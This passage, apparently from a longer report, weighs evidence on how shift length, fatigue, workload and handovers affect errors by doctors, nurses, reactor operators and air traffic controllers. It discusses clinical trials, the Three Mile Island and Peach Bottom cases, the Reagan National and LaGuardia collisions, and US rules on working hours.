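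Between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., interns had 0.69 attention failures an hour on the traditional schedule and 0.33 on the shorter one. On the shorter schedule, they worked 65 hours a week instead of 85 and slept nearly six hours more. They also napped before about 70% of their night shifts, which they could not do when a night shift followed a full day at work.

Better sleep is therefore a plausible but unproven reason for the fall in errors. Lockley and colleagues did not show that particular errors followed attention failures, and only 13 of the 20 interns had fewer attention failures at night on the new schedule. Interns still had many on that schedule, partly because they often got up between 4 and 6 a.m. to check on their patients before the morning round.

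### More errors on shorter shifts in children's units

Landrigan, Lockley and a largely new team later ran a bigger trial, ROSTERS, in six American children's intensive care units and published the results in 2020. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule that included shifts of at least 24 hours and eight months on one that limited shifts to 16 hours, in random order. The researchers again used observers and blinded reviewers.

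This time residents made more serious errors on the shorter schedule, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the longer one. For all staff, the rates were 181.3 and 131.5. After the researchers allowed for differences between units and periods, residents' serious errors were 53% more common on the shorter schedule, and their errors that injured a patient were four times as common.

Fatigue doesn't explain this, because residents slept almost four hours more a week on the shorter schedule. They slept less than four hours in 9% of 24-hour periods, compared with 25% on the longer schedule. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025) also note in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* that residents were less sleepy and had fewer attention failures.

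Results differed enormously between the units:

| Unit | Residents' serious errors on shorter shifts, relative to longer shifts |
|---|---|
| A | 0.24 |
| B | 1.25 (no clear difference) |
| C | 0.92 (no clear difference) |
| D | 1.51 |
| E | 5.90 |
| F | 2.38 |

A change of schedule seems unlikely to cut errors by three quarters in one unit and multiply them by six in another. Each unit tried each schedule only once, so a new consultant, a different group of residents or a more alert observer during one period could have distorted its result. The trial covered more than 7,000 admissions but made only six comparisons between schedules, one in each unit. If these units are a sample of all such units, a simple calculation from their results gives a typical effect of shorter shifts anywhere from halving errors to quadrupling them.

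The researchers thought workload was the most likely explanation. Residents had an average of 6.7 patients each on the longer schedule and 8.8 on the shorter one. Errors increased in the three units where residents had the most patients to begin with, and decreased in the unit where they had the fewest.

When the researchers adjusted for patients per resident, the result reversed, and shorter shifts appeared to reduce errors by 46%. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French guidance for intensive care published in 2025, concludes from the adjustment that the schedules did not differ. Neither conclusion is secure, because the estimate changed to a 26% reduction when the researchers divided workloads into four groups and to a 32% increase when they used three. The model had only 12 workload figures, one for each schedule in each unit, so it could not reliably separate the effect of more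 patients from other differences between units.

The trial measured what happened when these hospitals shortened shifts with the staff they had, whereas the adjusted figure is an attempt to estimate what would have happened if they had also kept the number of patients per resident the same.

### Trials that found little difference

In 2009, Parshuram and colleagues compared overnight shifts of 24, 16 and 12 hours for residents in two adult intensive care units in Toronto. There were 81, 76 and 78 injuries from medical care per 1,000 patient-days respectively, a difference well within the range of chance. Residents' ratings of their own sleepiness did not differ significantly either, though those on 24-hour shifts had more physical symptoms. Residents had been asleep before 28% of the 4 a.m. ratings, which may partly explain why the long shifts were no worse.

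Seven of the eight injuries that reviewers judged preventable happened on the 12-hour schedule. The Hospital for Sick Children's *Intensive Care Unit Resident Scheduling Trial (InCURS)*, which describes a larger follow-up trial now under way, treats these injuries as a sign that shifts shorter than 24 hours compromise safety. Eight events are too few to support that, and the 12-hour schedule also had the lowest death rate. Other staff thought that residents on the 16-hour schedule knew their patients least well, but those staff knew which schedule each resident was working.

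Two much larger American trials compared rules on working hours rather than particular schedules. Half of the training programmes kept the standard rules, which limited interns to 16 hours at a stretch. The other half could schedule longer shifts if they kept to an average of 80 hours a week. The FIRST trial covered 117 surgical programmes and 138,691 patients. According to HealthDay, the flexible rules did not increase deaths or serious complications, which affected 9.1% of patients under those rules and 9.0% under the standard ones.

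The second trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programmes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Longer resident shifts don’t threaten patient safety, study finds* reports that the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% under flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under standard ones. The researchers had decided in advance to treat flexible rules as acceptable if they were worse by less than one percentage point, and the rules met that test. The share still fell by 0.4 points more under the standard rules. If that difference were real, flexible rules would mean one extra death for every 250 patients, but the trial could not distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

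These trials are good evidence that relaxing the rules did not cause a large rise in deaths, but weaker evidence about the effects of doctors' fatigue. Not every intern works long shifts when the rules allow them, and senior surgeons, nurses and many others also affect whether a patient survives. A companion study to iCOMPARE, described in CHOP's *Longer Work Shifts by Residents Don’t Raise Risk to Patients*, found no difference between the groups in chronic sleep loss or alertness, as Daitch and colleagues report. If interns were equally rested on average under both sets of rules, comparing their patients can't show the effect of fatigue.

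Pooling the studies leaves it unclear whether shorter shifts reduce deaths. Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies, only eight of them randomised. Across all the pooled designs, shifts of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of death within 30 days. Most of that evidence comes from comparisons of outcomes before and after a rule change, and treatment may have improved over the same years. For non-surgical patients, the link between shorter shifts and fewer deaths disappeared when the reviewers excluded studies lasting more than five years. The randomised trials alone showed no significant effect on deaths, and the reviewers rated seven of the eight as having a high risk of bias. Four of the review's background references also look like placeholders, which is another reason for some caution.

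InCURS should provide a better test. Eighteen Canadian intensive care units are due to use a 16-hour schedule for one year and a 24-hour schedule for another, with handover training in both years. The main outcome is death in hospital within 90 days. The trial should have a more than 90% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in the death rate. It was still enrolling in late 2025.

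### Fatigue, workload and handovers

Lack of sleep impairs doctors. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes an analysis of 60 studies, which found that staying awake for less than 30 hours lowered residents' test performance by about 1.5 standard deviations. Shorter shifts can still fail to help patients, because the hospital has to cover the hours each doctor no longer works.

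If a hospital cuts its residents' hours from 80 to 64 a week without hiring anyone, the average number of residents present falls by a fifth and each has 25% more patients. To keep the workload the same, it needs 25% more residents. Landrigan's Boston trial increased the number of interns from three to four, which kept their daily workload roughly constant. ROSTERS did not require units to add residents, and each unit decided how to staff the new schedule.

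The heavier workload in ROSTERS probably had causes besides shorter hours. Weekly hours fell by about 10%, and patient-days were 7% higher on the shorter schedule. Together these changes would raise the number of patients per resident by about 18%, but the recorded rise was 31%. Some units may also have had fewer residents on the rota.

Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, and each one is a chance to lose information. In Boston, the interns had an hour of overlap each evening and a computer template for their notes, but they never fully adopted the template, and some teams did not hand over properly. The night intern then knew little about patients whom a colleague had admitted that day and sometimes described them badly on the morning round. Errors still fell, so the new schedule seems to have prevented more errors than the poor handovers caused.

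Handovers are also a weak explanation for the ROSTERS result. All six units handed over more patients each evening on the shorter schedule, yet errors clearly increased in only three. The researchers found no obvious link between a unit's handover process and its results. Workload fits the pattern better, but nobody has yet run a trial that randomly varies shift length and staffing separately, which is needed to measure the effect of each.

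### The I-PASS handover programme

The best-known attempt to improve handovers is I-PASS, which Starmer and colleagues tested in nine North American children's hospitals and reported in 2014. The name is an acronym for the steps of a handover. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points and asks questions.

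Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change, so the improvement did not depend on longer conversations.

The study had no control group. It compared each hospital before and after the programme, and something else could have changed in between. Error rates in the same unit can differ widely between two periods, as the ROSTERS results show. Injuries that no one could have prevented stayed at about three per 100 admissions. This is some evidence in the programme's favour, because those injuries should also have fallen if observers had simply recorded less or patients had been less ill.

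Errors fell significantly in six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, practice sessions, observation with feedback and a campaign to win over staff. The study can't show which parts reduced errors, so a hospital that only hands out the checklist can't assume it will get the same result. The participants were residents on general wards. Intensive care patients' conditions change faster and their treatment is more complicated, so the findings may not apply there.

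### Nurses' 12-hour shifts

Evidence on nurses is weaker because it comes mainly from observing them on the shifts they happened to work. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, a 2024 review, describes a study by Rogers and colleagues in which hospital nurses kept logs of their hours and mistakes. Nurses were about three times as likely to report an error on a shift of 12.5 hours or more as on one of 8.5 hours or less. They also reported more errors when they worked overtime.

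A longer shift gives a nurse more time to make a mistake, but 12.5 hours is only about one and a half times as long as eight, so the extra time explains a modest part of a threefold difference. Staffing may explain more of it. Nurses often stay past 12 hours because the ward is busy or a colleague has not arrived, and either could cause errors even in a nurse who is fully alert.

The 12.5-hour threshold also separates 12-hour shifts that end on time from those that run over, so the result is a better argument against overtime at the end of a long shift than against 12-hour shifts in general. Covering a day takes two handovers with 12-hour shifts and three with eight-hour shifts. A trial would have to measure errors over the whole day to find out which is safer for patients.

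### Applying the results to other operators

The trials with doctors mostly compared shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of up to 16. Lockley and colleagues point out that even the shorter Boston shifts exceeded the limits in transport and nuclear power. The trials therefore can't show whether cutting a controller's shift from ten hours to eight would prevent errors. The interns' naps are more relevant because a controller on the 2-2-1 schedule also has a few hours off before the midnight shift. However, the trial did not test naps separately.

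The staffing calculation applies to any job that someone must do round the clock. An air traffic facility that cuts hours without hiring may have to combine sectors, which gives each controller more traffic. A nuclear plant has a required minimum crew, so it is more likely to need overtime, which brings back the fatigue that shorter hours were meant to prevent. Both employers should track workload and overtime whenever they change a schedule, or they could blame shorter shifts for problems caused by a staff shortage.

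Losing continuity probably does more harm in intensive care than in air traffic control. A patient may stay for days, and the doctor who admitted them may remember details that never reached the notes. Most aircraft leave a controller's sector within the hour, and both controllers can watch the same screen during a relief briefing. Reactor crews are more like doctors, because a test or repair can last several shifts. In the Brazilian shutdown described earlier, the incoming foreman could have used the last step of I-PASS by repeating the boiler's status and asking whether the test had finished.

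## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators reconstruct a single event, sometimes second by second, from recordings, instrument logs and interviews, whereas error records and trials cover many shifts. Investigators can often prove what a display showed and when an operator responded, but they usually have to infer how tired or attentive the operator was because nobody was measuring it at the time.

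### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the cooling system but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. About half of the core melted, but little radioactivity reached the surrounding area.

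The crew did not know that the valve was open. Its light on the control panel had gone out, which they took to mean that it had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. The high temperature in the valve's drain pipe was a clue that it was open, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and the crew had come to think of a hot pipe as normal.

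The operators then made the loss of water worse by cutting back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, and instructors had taught the operators never to let it fill completely. A rising level usually means that the reactor has plenty of water, but because the valve at the top of the tank was stuck open, the level rose even though the reactor was losing water.

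A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny investigated the Three Mile Island accident. It found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind. The crew took eight minutes to discover that closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag was hanging over one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed.

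The commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also blamed their training, the written procedures and the design of the control room. The training had not covered this combination of signs, and candidates from the plant had scored above the national average in their licensing examinations, so skill decay doesn't explain the mistakes. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back their emergency water when the same kind of valve stuck open. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but no warning reached the Three Mile Island crew.

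The misleading light, the flood of alarms and the gap in training at Three Mile Island are well documented, but fatigue is inferred from the time of day. The *Case Study* by the Office of Technology Assessment mentions that the accident happened during the night shift, when alertness is lowest, but the timing doesn't show whether this crew would have done better at noon. The Halden simulator results suggest that a misleading valve indicator can cause a crew to fail even without fatigue.

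The leak stopped soon after a supervisor from another shift arrived and suggested closing a second valve behind the relief valve. He may have succeeded because he was less tired, or because he had not spent two hours believing the relief valve was shut. The accident led the nuclear industry to set up its own inspection body.

### Peach Bottom

In March 1987, the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. According to the *Case Study*, the NRC found that over at least five months, control room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties, especially between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Managers at several levels knew or should have known. Seven days after receiving the report, the NRC closed the plant, the first time it had ordered a shutdown because of operators' conduct.

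No accident had happened, but the NRC acted because it no longer trusted the company to correct the problem. In its order, the NRC called continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that the NRC later proposed a record fine of $1.25 million for the company and smaller fines for 33 of the plant's 36 licensed operators. Both reactors stayed shut for more than two years, mainly so that the company could fix its management.

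Operators certainly slept, but it is unclear why. The *Case Study* blames poor management combined with fatigue and disrupted body clocks. Most of the sleeping happened at night, which fits that explanation, but there was also less oversight at night, so an operator who wanted to sleep was less likely to be caught.

Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes a deliberate practice that managers tolerated. The NRC wanted to fine 33 of 36 operators, which supports this view, since a few exhausted people would not account for that many. Fatigue could also have contributed, because tired people are more likely to take up a habit that their managers allow. If so, a better schedule or stricter supervision alone would have solved only part of the problem.

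A later episode at the same plant shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect sleeping. In March 2007, the NRC received allegations that security guards were sleeping on duty. It wrote to the plant's owner, which replied in May that the guards were attentive. NRC inspectors came to the same conclusion on 22 August. In September, a New York television station broadcast videos that showed guards asleep in June and on 10 August. People tend to stay awake when an inspector is watching, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that they stay awake at other times.

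### Controllers asleep in 2011

Just after midnight on 23 March 2011, two airliners landed at Reagan National Airport in Washington without clearance because nobody in the tower answered their calls. The only person on duty was an experienced supervisor. He told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, that he had fallen asleep. He was working his fourth night shift in a row.

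More cases emerged over the next few weeks. A controller in Knoxville had slept for about five hours during a midnight shift in February, apparently on purpose. One in Seattle fell asleep on a morning shift while already facing discipline for sleeping at work. In Reno, the pilot of a medical flight carrying a patient could not reach the only controller in the tower for about 16 minutes and landed without his help. In response, the FAA added a second controller to night shifts at towers that had only one and lengthened the minimum rest between shifts.

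As at Peach Bottom, we know that the controllers slept but can only infer why. Four consecutive night shifts make fatigue a likely explanation for the supervisor, but he was not working a 2-2-1 schedule, so his case is little evidence about that schedule. The Knoxville controller may have been exhausted, or may have expected a quiet night. He slept for hours without causing an operational error, so his shift would not have stood out in the error records.

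The number of known cases depended partly on how hard people looked and partly on whether a pilot happened to call while the controller was asleep, so a run of cases doesn't mean that controllers had begun to sleep on duty more often. The Knoxville incident happened before the one at Reagan National but became public afterwards, when the FAA and journalists were looking for more cases.

### The collision near Reagan National

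Almost fourteen years later, the same tower was handling an Army helicopter and a regional jet when they collided over the Potomac River at 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes in unusual detail what the controllers were doing.

The tower had one position for aeroplanes taking off and landing, called local control, and another for helicopters. Under its procedures, different people should normally work the two positions between 10 a.m. and 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but the supervisor could combine them. On the day of the accident, a Wednesday, the positions were separate for only about an hour and 20 minutes. One controller was working both when the aircraft collided.

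| Time before the collision | Aircraft on the controller's frequencies | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

The controller's radio calls rose from about 4.5 a minute earlier in the evening to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes before the collision. He spent 60% of the final two minutes talking or listening to aircraft. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was handling ten aircraft. He said he would have asked for the positions to be split if two more helicopters had arrived.

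The controller had asked the jet's crew to land on a shorter runway to make room for departures, and the approach crossed a helicopter route. Two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that they had the jet in sight and would keep clear of it, an arrangement called visual separation. The NTSB thinks the instructor was probably looking at the wrong aircraft, because several were approaching and looked like a cluster of lights in the dark. The controller turned to other traffic and never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter.

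An automatic conflict alert went off 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could still see the jet, and then told them to pass behind it. Somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. FAA rules called for the controller instead to warn both crews of the other aircraft's position and, if possible, tell them to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB suggests that a short question took less mental effort for an already overloaded controller.

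Alarm fatigue may have played a part, but the evidence is mixed. The alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was, and controllers said it often went off when aircraft were in no danger. Investigators found five alerts in the last 18 minutes, and the supervisor could not remember the alert. But this controller reacted within seconds, whereas expert tower controllers in a study cited by the NTSB took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events.

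Investigators could count the aircraft and the radio calls, so the heavy workload is well established, but its effect on the controller's situation awareness is a reasonable inference from his own account and from which aircraft he was talking to. The NTSB concluded that the two positions should have been separate, but said only that a separate helicopter controller "might" have given the crew a better warning. Some of the tower's controllers preferred to combine the positions in light traffic because this spared them from coordinating with a colleague and let them build a fuller picture of the traffic.

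The tower was below its overall staffing target, but a shortage that evening was not why the positions were combined. It had enough people, and the supervisor could have called back one of the three certified controllers who were on a break. He told investigators that combining the positions was "standard" and that the tower had been working one helicopter at a time during the previous hour. The recordings show three to five in the last 20 minutes.

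### Time on position and fatigue at Reagan National

The controller had been on position for 80 minutes and his assistant for 52. The supervisor had been supervising for two hours and 25 minutes, after almost two hours in that and other positions. A union agreement limits controllers' time on position to two hours, but it doesn't cover supervisors. The NTSB concluded that the supervisor's long stint and complacency had probably made him less alert, and it recommended time limits for supervisors too.

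The evidence for reduced alertness is thin. Nobody tested the supervisor's attention. The NTSB relied on the length of his stint, his failure to notice the growing traffic, and a 1989 simulator study in which people took longer to detect complex conflicts after 90 minutes. This reasoning is partly circular, because poor alertness is also supposed to explain why he didn't notice the traffic. He might have missed it even ten minutes into his stint if he was used to seeing one person handle both positions.

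Bailey's error records contain very little data beyond two hours on position and cover controllers rather than supervisors, so they don't settle whether supervisors need a limit. A limit is still a sensible precaution, because supervisors watch other people work and have less to do than controllers. In experiments, attention suffers most in that kind of task.

The NTSB also concluded that none of the three was likely to be fatigued. It defined fatigue as the result of too little sleep, a disrupted body clock or a long time awake, and treated workload separately. The aviation definition given earlier includes workload, so the controller's overload could count as fatigue under it.

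Even on the narrower definition, the conclusion is a judgement based on the controllers' schedules and their accounts of their sleep. The controller had been awake for nearly 16 hours, since about 5 a.m. He said he felt fine and needed about five hours of sleep. People often misjudge how much sleep loss affects them, and here, too, nobody had measured his alertness.

### Warnings before the collision

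The most important causes the NTSB identified lay outside the tower that night. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not reviewed it regularly and had not acted on warnings. The air traffic system relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The controllers' overload and the helicopter crew's mistakes also contributed. The helicopter was above the route's 200-foot ceiling, probably because its altimeters read too low.

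Some of the warnings came from controllers. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving the helicopter route away from the runway approach. Members remembered raising the idea again later, but investigators found no record of the requests or of any reply. The group also wanted the FAA to mark three danger spots on the helicopter chart, including the site of the later collision. The charting office refused because its rules reserved the term "hotspot" for places on the ground.

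In 2023, the radar facility that sends aircraft to the airport had asked for fewer arrivals per hour. The tower's operations manager told investigators that district managers had called the request "too political". After the collision, the FAA lowered the maximum arrival rate on the main runway in good weather from 36 an hour to 30.

The tower's 2023 procedures required supervisors to record why they had combined the helicopter position with another or separated it. By June 2024, supervisors no longer had to record either the change or the reason. The NTSB thought this made them less likely to stop and consider the risk. Without a record, investigators also could not find out why someone had combined the positions on the afternoon of the accident.

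### The LaGuardia collision

The investigation of a more recent collision is still under way, so its findings are preliminary. At 11:37 p.m. on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died. Another 39 people went to hospital, six with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026).

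A controller had cleared the truck to cross so that it could reach another aircraft that had an emergency. Two controllers were working in the tower, one of them in two roles, and Fortune (2026) reports that traffic was unusually heavy. These conditions make overload plausible, but investigators have not yet said that it caused the mistaken clearance. The late hour also makes fatigue possible, but as with the accident at Three Mile Island, the hour alone does not prove it.

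The controller's mistake was only one of several failures. The controller tried to correct it, but a firefighter in the truck who heard someone call "stop, stop, stop" did not know who the message was for, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The truck also drove past the red lights at the runway entrance, which tell crossing traffic to wait and stayed on until about three seconds before the collision.

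LaGuardia had a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and is meant to warn controllers of likely collisions, but it gave no warning. The system combines radar with signals from transponders, devices that broadcast a vehicle's position. The fire truck had no transponder, so the system could detect it only by radar. AVweb, an aviation news site, reports that several vehicles were so close together that their radar traces kept merging and separating, which prevented the system from tracking them reliably.

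In May 2025, the FAA had urged airports with these systems to fit transponders to their vehicles. Two days after the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators still had to determine whether an alert could have prevented it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The truck entered the runway less than 20 seconds before impact, so a controller would have needed to notice the alert, understand it and reach the right driver in that time.

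A dispute about staffing followed in August. The FAA found that two other controllers had left work an hour early that night, according to ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026), and unnamed sources told ABC News that the agency wanted to fire them. *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Larson, Robbins and Rose, 2026) describes a wider argument about staffing and a practice controllers call the "early shove".

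The early departures may have broken the FAA's rules without causing the collision. If the two controllers had stayed, they might have taken over one of the combined roles or been on a break, as three certified controllers were at Reagan National. If leaving early was common, disciplining two people would not explain why supervisors allowed it. Investigators can examine both questions before the final report, which should appear 12 to 24 months after the accident, according to *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision* (Wilder, 2026).

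### Rates and hindsight

Investigators are good at finding out how an accident happened. Without the Three Mile Island investigation, few people would have guessed that an indicator light could go out while its valve stayed open. But investigators choose events because they ended badly, so their reports don't show how often the same conditions cause no accident. Supervisors at Reagan National may have combined the two positions on hundreds of busy evenings without a collision.

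Researchers could estimate how much combining the two positions raises the risk of a collision by comparing how often aircraft come dangerously close when one person works both positions and when two people do. Sign-on records show who was working each position, and radar data show how close the aircraft came. Researchers would also have to adjust for traffic, because supervisors are more likely to combine positions when few helicopters are flying.

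Radar data had already shown part of the danger. In March 2025, the NTSB reported that helicopters and commercial aeroplanes near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024, about twice a month. A search of NASA's voluntary, confidential reporting scheme found only 33 close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes there from 1988 to 2024, so anyone relying on those reports would have greatly underestimated the risk.

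Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome judged it more likely than those who weren't, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it.

The NTSB's criticism of the assistant controller at Reagan National may reflect hindsight. The agency concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft in the last two minutes before the collision instead of writing down what the helicopters were doing. But its report also describes such notes as a routine part of her job, and she could not have known that those two minutes would matter more than the previous fifty.

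The criticism of the helicopter route depends less on hindsight, because controllers had identified the crossing as dangerous before the accident and the FAA's charting office confirmed that it had received the request to mark it. The 2013 proposal is less certain, because the only evidence for it is what people recalled when investigators interviewed them after the collision. Even the documented request named three danger spots, and nobody could have known at which one an accident would happen.

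### Quigley's criticism of fatigue statistics

Regulators can try to estimate rates from investigations by recording the causes of each event in a database and adding them up. The totals will be too low if investigators don't look for a cause or can't prove it. Barry Quigley, a senior reactor operator, argued in a 1999 petition to the NRC that this was happening with fatigue. The NRC's chairman had told a congressman that few significant events at nuclear plants could be attributed to fatigue. Quigley accepted that the records showed this but thought they were wrong.

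The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Petition for rulemaking; Notice of receipt* summarises figures the petitioner took from the commission's database of human errors. The figures appear to cover 1996 to 1998.

| Problem | Entries from NRC inspections | Entries from industry reports |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | 87 | 11 |
| Excessive overtime or acute fatigue | 59 | 3 |
| Frequent overtime or cumulative fatigue | 28 | 0 |

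The last two rows contain 90 entries. Quigley compared them with 9,725 entries for poor work practices, inattention, careless decisions and failure to check one's own work, all of which can result from fatigue. He considered it highly unlikely that fatigue had caused less than 1% of these errors. He pointed out that the NTSB had linked fatigue to between 21% and 33% of serious transport events, depending on the mode of transport.

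The 90 fatigue entries seem to come from categories separate from the 9,725 errors, so comparing the two numbers to get 1% is misleading. The database doesn't show what share of those errors fatigue caused. The transport figures are not a good substitute, because they describe serious events and many of the nuclear entries were probably minor.

The difference between the two sources gave Quigley better evidence. NRC inspections produced 87 of the fatigue entries, and the industry's own reports produced only three. Companies may have been reluctant to blame their own schedules. But the categories cover overtime as well as fatigue, so inspectors may sometimes have recorded long hours without showing that those hours led to a mistake. The categories could also miss an operator who works normal hours but is tired at 4 a.m.

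Quigley gave several reasons why investigators might overlook fatigue. If someone leaves a valve in the wrong position, nobody may notice for weeks, and by then it is hard to establish how tired that person was. The database contained 392 entries for inadequate investigation of an event's causes. Quigley also said NRC staff found it hard to get overtime problems into inspection reports because the agency worried that companies would object.

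None of this shows how many nuclear errors fatigue caused, but it does make the low official count poor evidence that fatigue was unimportant. Quigley also argued that the NRC didn't need an exact count before acting. The agency had closed Peach Bottom without first linking the sleeping operators to a significant event, and he wanted it to treat fatigue the same way by setting enforceable limits on operators' working hours.

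## Limits on working hours, and whether they are kept

The NRC adopted enforceable limits on operators' hours in 2008, nine years after Quigley's petition, and nuclear plants have had to comply since 2009. US air traffic controllers and doctors in training also have limits, but the rules differ in how long people can work, how much rest they must have and who checks compliance.

### Rules for controllers, reactor operators and hospital staff

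| US operators | Longest period on duty | Minimum rest before the next shift |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers, before April 2024 | 10 hours | 8 hours, or 9 before a day shift |
| Controllers, under an April 2024 order | 10 hours | 10 hours, or 12 before a midnight shift |
| Reactor operators | 16 hours in any 24 | 10 hours, or 8 when a crew changes schedule |
| Residents | 24 hours, plus up to 4 for handover and teaching | 14 hours after a 24-hour shift; 8 recommended otherwise |
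| Nurses and fully trained doctors | No national limit | No national minimum |

A reactor operator can work a longer day than a controller, but Part 26 of the NRC's regulations limits consecutive long days. An operator may work no more than 26 hours in any 48, so one who works 16 hours one day can work only ten the next. Operators may work no more than 72 hours in any seven days, and must have a break of at least 34 hours in any nine-day period.

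Operators on 12-hour shifts must also average two and a half days off a week, which leaves 54 hours of work. The NRC's *Alternative to Minimum Days Off Requirements* (2011) proposed another way to comply. Under the version the agency adopted, plants can instead keep each person's average to 54 hours a week over up to six weeks.

A plant needs a waiver to exceed these limits. The shift manager must decide that the extra hours are necessary to prevent or deal with a safety problem. A supervisor must then assess the person face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. Plants must also assess anyone who seems impaired by fatigue or who reports being too tired to work safely. The assessor can't clear people just because their hours were within the limits.

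Controllers can also declare themselves too tired to work. They then take leave or do other duties, and may return to directing traffic once they have recovered. The FAA panel found weaknesses in this protection. A committee can reject a controller's fatigue report if it decides that the controller knew, or should have known, about a breach of the rules. Fear of punishment may also stop tired controllers from reporting fatigue. When a colleague is off sick on a night shift, the remaining controller may have nobody to take over.

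The ten-hour limit covers only operational duty, such as directing aircraft. Training and office work have no equivalent limit, although they also add to the hours a person has been awake.

The two-hour limit on time on position can conflict with the longer rest breaks that controllers take on midnight shifts. In 2010 a working group recommended that these breaks last two and a half hours. If only two controllers are on duty, a break that long would keep the other on position past the limit. The FAA had set neither a minimum nor a maximum length for night breaks, and the panel wanted a guaranteed minimum. It also questioned whether one limit on time on position suits every facility and every hour of the day.

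The body that accredits hospital training programmes limits residents to 80 hours a week averaged over four weeks, so two weeks of 100 hours followed by two of 60 would comply. In 2011 it also limited interns to 16-hour shifts, but it dropped that limit in 2017, after the FIRST trial.

Medical residents have often exceeded their limits on working hours. Landrigan and colleagues surveyed American interns during the first year of the 80-hour rule and reported in 2006 that 84% had exceeded at least one limit in at least one month. Official reports may show fewer breaches, because a resident who reports one could endanger their training programme's accreditation.

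The largest gap is that these limits end when training does. A senior doctor in the same intensive care unit can work any hours the hospital accepts. Some states stop hospitals from forcing nurses to work overtime, but nurses can usually volunteer for it. A nurse with two jobs can also finish a night shift at one hospital and start a day shift at another. The European Union's Working Time Directive limits employed doctors and nurses to an average of 48 hours a week and requires 11 hours of rest in every 24, but it lets countries make exceptions.

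### Fixed limits and fatigue risk management

A fixed limit usually treats all hours alike. Eight hours off from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and eight hours off from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. satisfy the same rule, but most people sleep far better at night. A fatigue risk management system is meant to account for such differences. The employer estimates how tired a schedule will make people, measures how tired they become, changes the schedule if necessary and checks whether the change worked.

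According to the FAA panel, the software airlines use to schedule pilots typically includes a mathematical model that predicts fatigue from the likely timing and amount of sleep. US airlines can also use a fatigue risk management system as an alternative way to comply with the rules on pilots' hours.

Such a system needs records of the hours people actually worked, because overtime and shift swaps can make a reasonable schedule exhausting. It also needs a measure of sleep or alertness, a count of the people who said they were too tired to work, and error rates adjusted for exposure. Without these, the employer can't tell whether a new schedule has helped.

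The FAA has had a fatigue risk management system for controllers since 2011, but in 2024 it still kept no central record of their planned schedules. Each of its 313 facilities set its own, perhaps 40 to 60 per facility. The agency bought a scheduling tool in 2010 for $17 million, and by 2018 the estimated cost of that tool and a second one had reached $42.1 million. Yet in March 2024 supervisors were still scheduling controllers by hand.

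The equivalent of one and a half full-time employees were primarily responsible for the system. They had at least 30 activities under way or planned for 2024, and at least 31 sets of educational material. The panel found little sign that anyone had checked whether this work reduced fatigue, or even whether controllers read the material.

Fixed limits are easier to enforce than an employer's own fatigue system, because a controller, a manager and an inspector can all work out whether someone has had ten hours off. An employer that runs its own system has to judge the risks of schedules it may badly want to use. The panel considered fixed limits necessary but not sufficient. They can rule out the worst schedules, and measuring fatigue can identify schedules that comply with the limits but still leave people exhausted.

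### Ten weeks of controllers' records

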